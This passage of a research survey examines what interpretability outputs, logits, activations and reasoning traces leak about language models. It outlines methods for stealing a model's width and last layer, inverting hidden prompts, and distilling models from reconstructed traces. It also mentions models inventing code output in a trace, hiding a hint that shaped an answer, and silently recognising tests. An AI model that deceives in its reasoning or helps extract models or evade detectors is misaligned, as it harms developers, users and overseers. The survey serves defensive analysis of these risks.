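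In a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of one, the last layer might multiply the single activation by 2, −3 and 0.5. An activation of 1 then produces the logits (2, −3, 0.5), and an activation of 4 produces (8, −12, 2). All possible outputs lie on one line, so an observer can tell that the width is one. The line's direction also reveals the last layer, except for its scale, because doubling the layer and halving the activation would leave every output unchanged. In a model with a width of 4,096, the outputs lie in a flat space of 4,096 dimensions. Once an observer has collected 4,096 linearly independent outputs, every new output is a weighted sum of them.

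Developers often keep the width secret because it gives a rough idea of the whole model's size. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* explains that the parameters in each layer belong to a few square matrices whose sides grow with the width. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the parameters per layer.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They used only the API, the interface through which customers' programs query a model:

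| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. The researchers copied the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. The copies were almost exact, apart from an unknown mixing of the activations that no one can determine from outputs alone. This mixing is the equivalent, in a wider model, of the unknown scale in the toy model.

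The last layer is a small part of a model. In the LLaMA example, it has 131 million of about 7 billion parameters, or 2 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. They also left open whether this kind of theft is any more dangerous than training a copy on the model's answers.

In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, which estimated the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. Nearly 6,000 outputs indicated a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, though gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more if it used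 a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the model for each token. The width estimate is plausible, but the size estimate depends on gpt-3.5-turbo having typical proportions.

Both studies combined two API features. The APIs returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but they also had a feature called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words. By raising a token's logit, a customer could make any token likely enough to appear in the results. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI, for instance, stopped showing customers how a bias had changed the probabilities.

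This made the attack more expensive but still possible, because a customer could see which token ranked highest. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 with probabilities and $16,000 without them. Someone who had paid for the map could also publish it, letting others reconstruct further outputs cheaply. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API that doesn't offer logit bias.

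Later work has extracted other details. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the fact that many models normalise their activations just before the last layer. The normalisation confines the outputs to a many-dimensional ellipse within the flat space, and the shape of the ellipse gives further parameters of the last layer. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified a model's number format from only 20 log-probabilities, obtained in a single request. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 computed logits with 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The number format reveals much less than a layer of weights, but extracting it requires no logit bias, so the changes of 2024 do not prevent it.

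Customers can also benefit from this kind of leak. Two models are very unlikely to share an output space, so the space works as a fingerprint. If a model's outputs change but the space stays the same, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. If the space changes too, the developer has retrained the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that customers could use this to detect unannounced updates, or to catch a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence. They argue that these uses outweigh the harm to developers, since a competitor gains little from knowing the width.

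### Prompts and training data from token probabilities

A language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including text the observer can't see. *Language Model Inversion* (2023), by John Morris and colleagues, trained a separate model to reconstruct hidden prompts from these probabilities. The researchers tried several levels of access, from the full list of probabilities to text alone. With only text, they could still reconstruct prompts by estimating enough of the probabilities from repeated samples.

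*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the probabilities from several successive tokens to recover hidden prompts. It needs only as many probabilities per token as the model's width, because the rest can be calculated from those. The method recovered more prompts exactly than earlier methods did, but its reconstructions are often approximate and come with no guarantee. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) presents a method that doesn't use probabilities. It is designed to recover a user's prompt from a single response and a chatbot's system prompt from many. Hiding probabilities therefore makes hidden prompts harder to recover but doesn't fully protect them.

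In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple measured how much information about an input remains at each stage of a model. They asked three open models that accept images whether a picture contained a certain object, and each model answered with a single word, yes or no. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture from the model's activations and logits. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would score 50 in both columns.

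| What the observer sees | Size of the object (large or small) | Whether a person is in the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, best layer | 89 | 94 |
| About 500 final logits | 87 | 92 |
| About 70 final logits | 81 | 73 |
| "Yes" and "no" logits estimated at every layer | 81 | 75 |
| Only the top 20 final logits | 67 | 58 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 56 | 50 |

The questions in the last column were not about a person, so answering them did not require reporting one. The 20-logit row is the most realistic, because Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models give customers the top 20. The leak at that level is modest. The probes did better than chance after training on as few as 100 queries and stopped improving at around 5,000.

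The fourth row is an interpretability output. A tool called the tuned lens converts each layer's activations into provisional logits, which show how the answer develops inside the model. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that these provisional logits reveal about as much as the same number of final logits. But when they used a more flexible probe on the provisional logits, its accuracy was 84 percent for the object's size and 90 percent for the person. They did not try that probe on the final logits, so the near tie in the table may understate what the lens adds.

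These leaks matter only if someone other than the person who sent the photograph sees the logits. A customer who uploads a photograph already knows who is in it, but an outside researcher might learn this from a file of logits even if the photographs were removed for privacy.

Token probabilities can also help show whether one model derives from another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a developer checks the probabilities that a rival's model gives to passages from the developer's own training data. If the rival provides only text, the developer can estimate the probabilities by sampling. On the open model OLMo-7B, estimates from up to 16 samples per passage ranked the passages in nearly the same order as the true probabilities did. The test requires access to the training data and doesn't recover any records from it.

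### Prompts from activations

When two different inputs produce the same output, no one can tell from the output alone which input produced it. The bank's formula, for example, gives the refused applicant and an empty application the same score. If the bank had drawn its three weights at random from a continuous range, the chance of such an exact tie would have been zero.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different prompts, they treat the distance between the model's activations at the last token as a function of the model's parameters. This function is smooth enough that it must be zero either for all parameters or only on a set of parameters with zero volume. They rule out the first case by showing that some parameters separate the two prompts. Randomly initialized parameters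 therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it. So almost certainly, no two prompts produce the same activations at the last token.

The proof covers models that read text from left to right, which includes most chatbots. It assumes that the model's components are smooth, that its parameters start from a continuous random distribution, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps of limited size. A developer could deliberately make the result fail, for instance by giving two tokens identical internal representations.

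The theorem also assumes exact numbers, while computers round them. A list of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and specifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. For prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible lists, so some prompts must share one. These ties may involve only meaningless strings of tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they compared the activations for 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models. They also found none after adding every possible next token to ten of the most similar prompts, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the parameters to as few as 4 bits produced no ties either.

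Even if only one prompt could have produced a set of activations, finding it may be hard. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts from GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, using the activations at every token position in one layer. They got every token right in 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Ten of these prompts were random strings, which the method could not have recovered just by guessing likely English. They also recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts from two larger open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the models' parameters rounded to 4 bits. Recovery took about nine minutes per prompt on Llama, the larger of the two.

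All these tests assumed that the attacker could run the model and had the activations for every token. Someone who received activations from a closed model, without access to its parameters, could not use the same method. The theorem implies that the last token's activations are enough in principle to recover the input, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of GPT-2, also assumes activations for every position and treats the computation as the main difficulty.

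*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from the activations to the next-token distribution. By this argument, the exact probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary would almost certainly identify the prompt. A service that returns 20 rounded probabilities discloses much less, and the theorem does not guarantee that these identify the prompt.

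Companies also store activations as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a passage so that software can search for similar ones. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from embeddings by refining its guess over several rounds. The reconstructions were approximate, as in their work on token probabilities, but one made from a medical note may still contain the diagnosis.

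Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data. That opinion concerned what a model retains from training, not the activations it computes for a new prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' argument is strong for complete activations from an open model, from which they recovered the exact text, but weaker for a few selected activations from a closed model, which nobody in these studies has turned back into text.

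The risk also depends on whose prompts produced the activations. An auditor who wrote the test questions learns nothing new about them from the resulting activations. But if a research team receives activations from real users' conversations, it has received those conversations in another form, even if the company has deleted the text.

Adding noise to the activations before sharing them protects the text only if the noise is large enough. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the exact text can still be recovered if the noise is smaller than half the gap between the two closest candidates for the next token. With larger noise, recovery is no longer guaranteed, but it may still be possible.

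### Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs

Most published feature dictionaries describe open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models, and its successor covers Gemma 3. Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen-Scope covers Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) announced more dictionaries for three Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Anthropic's public tools also draw attribution graphs for open-weight models. Anthropic has published selected graphs and descriptions of activations in its research on its own closed models.

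A dictionary for an open-weight model reveals no secret parameters, because the parameters are already public, but it does save other people the work of training one. He et al. used 14 specialised processors to train theirs, and note that the expense is one reason so few dictionaries are available. An attacker with the same equipment could have trained one anyway, so publishing it only saves them the cost of the computing.

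A full dictionary for a closed model would disclose at least the model's width at the layer it covers. Each entry is a list with one number per activation, so the length of the list is the width. Developers have tried to keep this number private, and OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold it for two of its models. Raw activations disclose the width in the same way. An attribution graph does not, because it shows only which internal features were active and how strongly they were connected.

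An attribution graph shows the prompt, since some of its nodes are the prompt's words. This is harmless in a published example such as "The National Digital Analytics Group", because the researchers made up the prompt. But if a developer drew a graph to investigate a user's complaint, releasing it would disclose part of the conversation even without an attack. Removing the words would help only partly, because the labels on the remaining nodes often describe the same subject.

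A public dictionary of a model's internal features may show the passages that activate each feature most strongly. If those passages come from private conversations or confidential training data, publishing them leaks that data, as did the explanations that returned past borrowers' records.

He and colleagues avoided this problem. They trained their dictionaries on activations from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and used a separate part of the collection for evaluation. To find the internal features involved in refusing a request, they wrote their own example of a harmful question and a refusal. They needed neither users' conversations nor the data Alibaba used to train the models for either step. Public web pages can still contain personal information, but displaying a passage from them adds little to what a search engine already shows and doesn't reveal whether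 the model learned from that passage.

A feature dictionary trained on private conversations might also memorise unusual ones, much as a summary tree can overfit the records used to build it. A dictionary trained only on public text has no private records to memorise, although it could still reflect some of what the model learned. None of the 25 attacks that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed uses a feature dictionary or an attribution graph of a language model, so both possibilities remain untested in those studies. They describe work on text and language-model explanations as sparse, so the lack of results is little evidence of how large the risk is.

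Developers can't withdraw a dictionary once others have copied it, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend privacy tests before any release of this kind. A test of a dictionary could check whether its entries distinguish its training texts from similar texts it wasn't trained on.

Dictionaries might also help someone change a model's behaviour. He and colleagues found that amplifying some internal features made the Qwen3 models more likely to refuse requests. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, cite evidence that internal features overlap in similar ways across models, and that adversarial examples can exploit the overlap. If so, a dictionary for an open-weight model could reveal something about a closed one. Lee and colleagues list defences against attacks informed by interpretability among the field's open problems. None of this work measures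 how much an attacker gains from a published dictionary.

### Charts and findings in plain language

The most processed outputs are charts and written findings, such as those a developer publishes when it releases a model. They contain far less information than activations do. Ten bars labelled with whole percentages contain at most 67 bits. An arbitrary 20-token prompt takes about 340 bits, at 17 bits per token, and a single list of 4,096 activations could hold nearly 200 such prompts. Ordinary English takes fewer bits because it is more predictable, but a chart usually averages over hundreds of prompts, so it contains almost nothing specific to any one of them.

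Averages can expose individuals if there are enough of them about the same people. A 2008 attack on pooled genetic data used published averages for a very large number of genetic markers. By comparison, a chart of how often one internal feature was active in five kinds of conversation contains only five averages. The risk would increase if a developer published the average activity of every feature in a large dictionary for the same small group of users.

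A written finding can disclose something important in a single sentence. Anthropic's researchers, for example, disclosed that half-translated training data had led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to reply in Russian. Readers could not easily have found this fault from the model's answers, yet the disclosure revealed no parameters or personal details. The finding that the model sometimes appeared to recognise tests without saying so also revealed neither, since it concerns the model's general behaviour.

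The example chosen to illustrate a finding may be more sensitive than the finding. A developer could report the share of conversations in which a model infers the user's occupation, without identifying anyone. If the developer also printed a natural language autoencoder's description of the model's activations from a real user's conversation, the description might include that person's occupation and the subject of the conversation. It might also include invented details that could lead readers to believe something false about the user. The developer could illustrate the finding equally well with a prompt written for the purpose.

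## Reasoning traces and the copying of language models

Language models learn from text, so another company could train a model on a reasoning trace, whereas it could do little with a chart of internal features. Researchers call it distillation when one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. A trace that explains an answer to a reader can therefore also teach a rival's model to produce similar answers.

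### One text with two uses

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives an example involving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The problem is to find the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). A student model trained only on the answer, −1/3, learns almost nothing about vectors. The working gives ka + b as (k − 3, 2k + 2) and a − 3b as (10, −4), then finds k from the fact that parallel vectors have proportional entries. A student trained on this working can use the same method on other vectors.

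Traces are also long. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download, wrote about 6,100 tokens per problem on average. The student learns to predict each of those tokens, so a trace offers far more to learn from than a short answer, much as a gradient gives someone copying a classifier many numbers instead of one.

A trace is less reliable as an explanation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that often solves problems by writing a program and then the program's output. For the square root of 10 × 15 × 24, it wrote a few lines of code and the correct output, "60.0". But the model had made up the output without running the code, so a reader who trusted the trace would be wrong about where the number came from. Traces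 can also omit what influenced an answer. For example, a model might choose the answer that a user hinted at, then write a derivation that never mentions the hint.

The text of a trace still affects the answer, because the model uses what it has already written as input when it continues. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) draws on research that found that a few sentences in a trace disproportionately influence the result. A trace therefore shows some of what went into an answer, but not necessarily all of it.

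None of this matters much to a rival, who only needs written reasoning that teaches a useful method, and an invented derivation can do that as well as a real one.

### What traces add to answers

Distillation from written reasoning began as a way to make training more efficient. *Hiding in Plain Sight* traces the idea to work from 2023, including *Distilling Step-by-Step* by Hsieh and colleagues. Developers began to worry about theft once student models could match their teachers at a fraction of the cost. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites evidence that tens of thousands of traces were enough to give a student comparable reasoning ability.

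Zhang and colleagues compared what a student learns from answers, summaries and full traces. They gave R1 10,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic, and used its outputs to train two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics:

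| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| R1's answers and summaries of its traces | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| R1's answers and full traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Adding full traces to the answers raised accuracy by 6.6 to 22.1 points. But training on answers alone made Qwen worse than it was before training, so a sensible rival would skip it. Compared with the untrained students, the gains from full traces were 1 to 17.5 points. On a programming test, traces raised Qwen's score from 28.9 to 33.2 percent but lowered Llama's from 13.1 to 9.8 percent.

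The students were also far from copies of R1, which scored 87.1 percent on JEEBench, twice the better student's score. The experiment didn't measure fidelity either, so it doesn't show whether the students picked up R1's particular mistakes, which an attacker planning evasion would want a copy to share.

A rival can also improve its model without a teacher, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with known solutions, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Javaheri and colleagues used three mathematics benchmarks to test how much a teacher's traces add to this method. The small model Llama-3.2-3B averaged 24.3 percent accuracy with reinforcement learning alone, and 30.5 percent when it was trained on traces first. Adding traces raised a small Gemma model's average from 14.7 to 21.5 percent. Three small Qwen models, which started with higher scores,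 gained only 0.5 to 1.3 points from the traces.

Traces seem to help by widening the range of problems the student can solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes more frequent. This would explain why a student can benefit from traces that barely improve its accuracy at first.

For a company with the resources for reinforcement learning, these gains of 0.5 to 6.8 points are a better estimate of marginal leakage than the larger differences in the table. The gains come from students with at most 3 billion parameters and teachers with at most 14 billion, all working on mathematics. A student could gain much more from a leading model, but a large company's student might also have less to gain.

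### What companies show their users

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return plain reasoning through their APIs, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Customers receive the full answer and can get a summary of the trace. Javaheri and colleagues found that Claude's summaries were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose. For GPT-5.4 mini, Zhang and colleagues measured a median summary of 592 tokens and estimated that the traces were about four times as long. They could estimate this because OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning and so reports how many tokens the model used.

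Preventing distillation is a common reason for hiding reasoning traces. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the traces, citing competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor them itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes tools that look for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, and plans for safeguards that would make its outputs less useful to rivals without making them worse for customers. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, Google has reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, describes written reasoning as a prime target in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

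Hiding traces also reduces the risks of evasion and privacy leaks. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* points out that traces can contain users' data, secrets from the conversation, harmful information that the final answer leaves out, and clues to how the model decides what to refuse. Summaries can filter some of this out, and Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries stop models from revealing memorised passwords and access keys. A company could therefore have good reasons to summarise traces even if summaries did nothing to prevent distillation.

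### Whether summaries protect the model

An attacker who has only an answer and a summary can ask another model to fill in the missing steps. The result may differ from the hidden trace, but it can still serve as training material. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.4 mini, with a helper model that had learned from R1's traces how to expand short explanations into long ones. These are the students' accuracies in percent:

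| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

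Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Llama scored 52.4 percent on MATH500 with reconstruction, compared with 16.4 percent when trained directly on the answers and summaries. Most of that difference arose because direct training made the model worse. Llama scored 42.1 percent before either kind of training, so reconstruction improved its score by about 10 points.

The middle rows isolate the effect of the summaries. Adding them to the answers raised scores by between 2.1 and 5.2 points. OpenAI could therefore have made this attack slightly less effective by withholding the summaries, but the students would have kept most of their gains, for instance on JEEBench with Qwen.

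The attacker may not have needed GPT-5.4 mini. In the last row, R1's own traces, which anyone can generate, did as well as the reconstructed ones or better in three of the four columns. The helper had also learned from R1, so some of the improvement in the rows above may have come from R1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and expect reconstruction to be most useful against a model much stronger than any the attacker can use freely. When they trained the helper on traces from a much weaker model, the students beat their untrained scores by 0.2 to 6.2 points.

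Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the attack and tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they also had full traces, obtained through a security weakness that they reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on reconstructed traces did about as well as those trained on the real ones. They had no full Gemini traces for comparison because Google had already fixed the weakness.

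In a similar test with an open teacher, the student trained on reconstructed traces did worse immediately after distillation than the one trained on full traces, but reinforcement learning then closed the gap. This comparison covers two of the harder benchmarks and omits an easier one, on which reconstructed traces sometimes made the student lose more of its existing abilities. The helper received the teacher's answers as well as the summaries, so the comparison with full traces doesn't show how much the summaries alone gave away.

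Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that summarising a trace doesn't stop a small student model from learning mathematics from it. They don't show how well the attack would work for a company trying to match a leading model on long programming tasks.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Accusations of distillation became prominent in early 2025, when R1's performance led to claims that its developer, DeepSeek, had trained on American models' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers rebutted the claims, but similar ones returned in 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

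| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, computer vision; later, Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and other technical evidence, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It argued that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that models built this way were unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards.

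The US government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The news site MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024 from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

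Chinese officials had already answered this charge in private, telling American officials in July that distillation was a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

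The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The published figures can't settle how much the exchanges improved a company's model, because they only count how many it collected. The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the benefit varies a good deal between student models, but the students they tested were hundreds of times smaller than the Chinese companies' largest models. The Americans making the accusations have commercial or political interests in the outcome, as do the Chinese officials denying them.

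### Copying that doesn't need traces

Most of the activity that Anthropic described would have been possible without access to hidden reasoning. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and sought Claude's coding and tool-use abilities. When a model fixes a program, its edits and commands are visible because they are what the customer pays for. A student model can learn from those steps, and Anthropic can't hide them without making Claude useless for the task.

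Ordinary answers are enough for other purposes too. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, whose traces OpenAI hid, and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which don't produce separate hidden traces, to generate training material in languages other than Chinese.

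DeepSeek's requests are harder to classify. Anthropic says the prompts asked Claude to imagine, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed response. The result looks like a reasoning trace and can serve the same purpose in training, but it is an ordinary answer to an ordinary request, so hiding Claude's actual reasoning would not prevent this. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which requires only a score.

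Moonshot's later attempt to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces is the clearest case of hidden reasoning being the target. Anthropic doesn't give a separate count for this attempt.

To stop copying through ordinary answers, companies have to identify who is asking and notice suspicious patterns across many requests. Two reports suggest that such measures work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If both reports are right, blocking accounts slowed at least one company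 and sent another to different models, but neither case is evidence that hiding reasoning traces had any effect.

### What readers lose

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* argues that hiding traces deprives users of valuable information. The vector problem shows how little a summary can offer instead. GPT-5.4 mini's summary begins with a plan to compute "k as a + b", when the problem calls for ka + b, and ends with assurances about being clear and thorough. The answer contains the correct working, so a student checking their homework would learn more from it than from the summary. The student also couldn't tell whether the model had briefly misread the problem or the summarising had introduced the mistake.

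Full traces often include false starts, as R1's do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these false starts are why tidier reconstructed traces sometimes taught student models better than the originals. But a false start can help a human reader, because it may show that the model nearly chose a different answer or dropped an approach for a bad reason. A tidy reconstruction would hide this. Rivals can therefore replace a hidden trace more easily than readers can, because only readers need to know what the model actually wrote.

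Developers could instead publish traces altered to make them bad training material. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, which changes the teacher model's choice of words so that a student model trained on its traces performs worse. Even the mildest setting cut the teacher's performance by 10 percent, which they consider too much for a commercial service. Users would also have received less natural explanations. The student did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning it did almost as well as one trained on unaltered traces, so the method would have done little to hinder a determined rival.

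## Do the findings on classifiers carry over to large models?

Companies guard reasoning traces more closely than most other interpretability outputs, yet rivals can do much of their copying without them. The same may be true of other outputs and other attackers. Most of the evidence that explanations help attackers comes from services that explain small classifiers on request, and a developer that publishes a chart about a chatbot is doing something rather different. Anyone who argues for withholding an interpretability output has to defend five premises:

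1. The output carries information that the model's ordinary answers do not.
2. It is the kind of information an attack needs.
3. An attacker can collect enough of it.
4. The attacker could not get the same benefit more cheaply elsewhere.
5. The harm exceeds what withholding the output would cost.

If the bank otherwise discloses only its decisions, the loan scorer's gradient easily satisfies the first four premises. A single gradient gives a copier the weights, which would otherwise take a long series of trial applications to work out. Only the last premise is disputable, because publishing the rule can also help honest applicants. For language models, the result depends on which interpretability output is published and who wants it.

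### Information an attack can use

Almost every interpretability output reveals something that the model's answers don't. Readers of Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, learned why an early version had replied in Russian. But an attacker needs information about the particular thing under attack. They need to know which change to a given input would alter a classifier's decision if they want to evade it, or something that depends on a particular borrower's record if they want to expose that borrower. Gradients, counterfactuals and influence scores supply this kind of information, whereas an attribution graph of how a model completed one acronym mostly explains that single completion.

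Findings about a model's internals may not hold for even slightly different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as carrying out a task, on 136 pairs of task variants, such as two kinds of arithmetic problem. In only 43 pairs did each variant's circuit also account for the model's behaviour on the other variant. In 86 pairs this worked in one direction, and in seven it worked in neither.

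Some findings would be useful to an attacker even though they contain no internal data. Suppose a developer reports that its misuse detector, a probe on the model's activations, misses requests in a certain language. An attacker would learn where the detector is weak, and the report would be just as useful if the developer had found the weakness by ordinary testing. The risk of evasion depends on whether a finding exposes a gap in a safeguard that is still in use.

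### Services and published reports

A classifier service typically returns an explanation with every answer, so an attacker can choose each input to fill a gap left by the previous answers. The exact attack on decision trees works this way, and so does the evasion of image classifiers, which took thousands of queries about nearly identical pictures. Readers of a published report see only a fixed set of examples that the developer selected, and can't request more.

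Copying a larger model also takes more information. The loan scorer has four parameters to recover, while a fairly small language model has 7 billion. Even if each number in a list of 4,096 activations revealed one parameter, a copier would need about 1.7 million lists, and nobody has shown that this many would be enough.

The proofs of exact recovery cover only simple models, so they don't show that large models can be recovered the same way. Gradients helped Milli and colleagues less as the networks grew. Oksuz and colleagues note that AUTOLYCUS copied several simple tabular models well but got no useful help from pixel-level explanations of images. This trend gives no reason to expect exact recovery of large models, though it doesn't prove that they are safe from copying through explanations.

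Researchers copied one layer of two commercial language models almost exactly. That layer is linear, like the loan scorer, and the API answered as many queries as they paid for. The important difference is therefore between services that answer queries and published reports, and developers can use a language model for either. If a developer let anyone request an attribution graph for any prompt, attackers could choose their queries as they do with a classifier.

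One disadvantage of fixed releases is that the developer can't limit their use afterwards. Someone who downloads a feature dictionary can apply it to any number of prompts if they have the model's activations for those prompts. They can compute the activations if the model is open-weight. If it is closed, they would have the dictionary's labels and directions but no activations to apply them to.

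### Attackers by goal and access

People attack models for different reasons, and an output that helps one attacker may be worthless to another:

| Attacker and goal | Likely access | Outputs that would help | Cheaper alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant or fraudster who wants a favourable decision | A few queries about their own case | Counterfactuals, gradients, signed attributions | Trial and error, if repeated attempts go unnoticed |
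| Rival developer who wants a competing model | Many paid accounts | Full reasoning traces, general findings about training | Ordinary answers, open-weight models |
| Person who wants help that a model refuses to give | An ordinary account | Findings about gaps in current safeguards | Open-weight models |
| Data thief who wants personal information | Leaked, shared or stolen files | Activations, influential training records, attributions for a named person | Often none |
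| State with any of these goals | All of the above, plus spies and hackers | Any of the above | Theft of the model itself |

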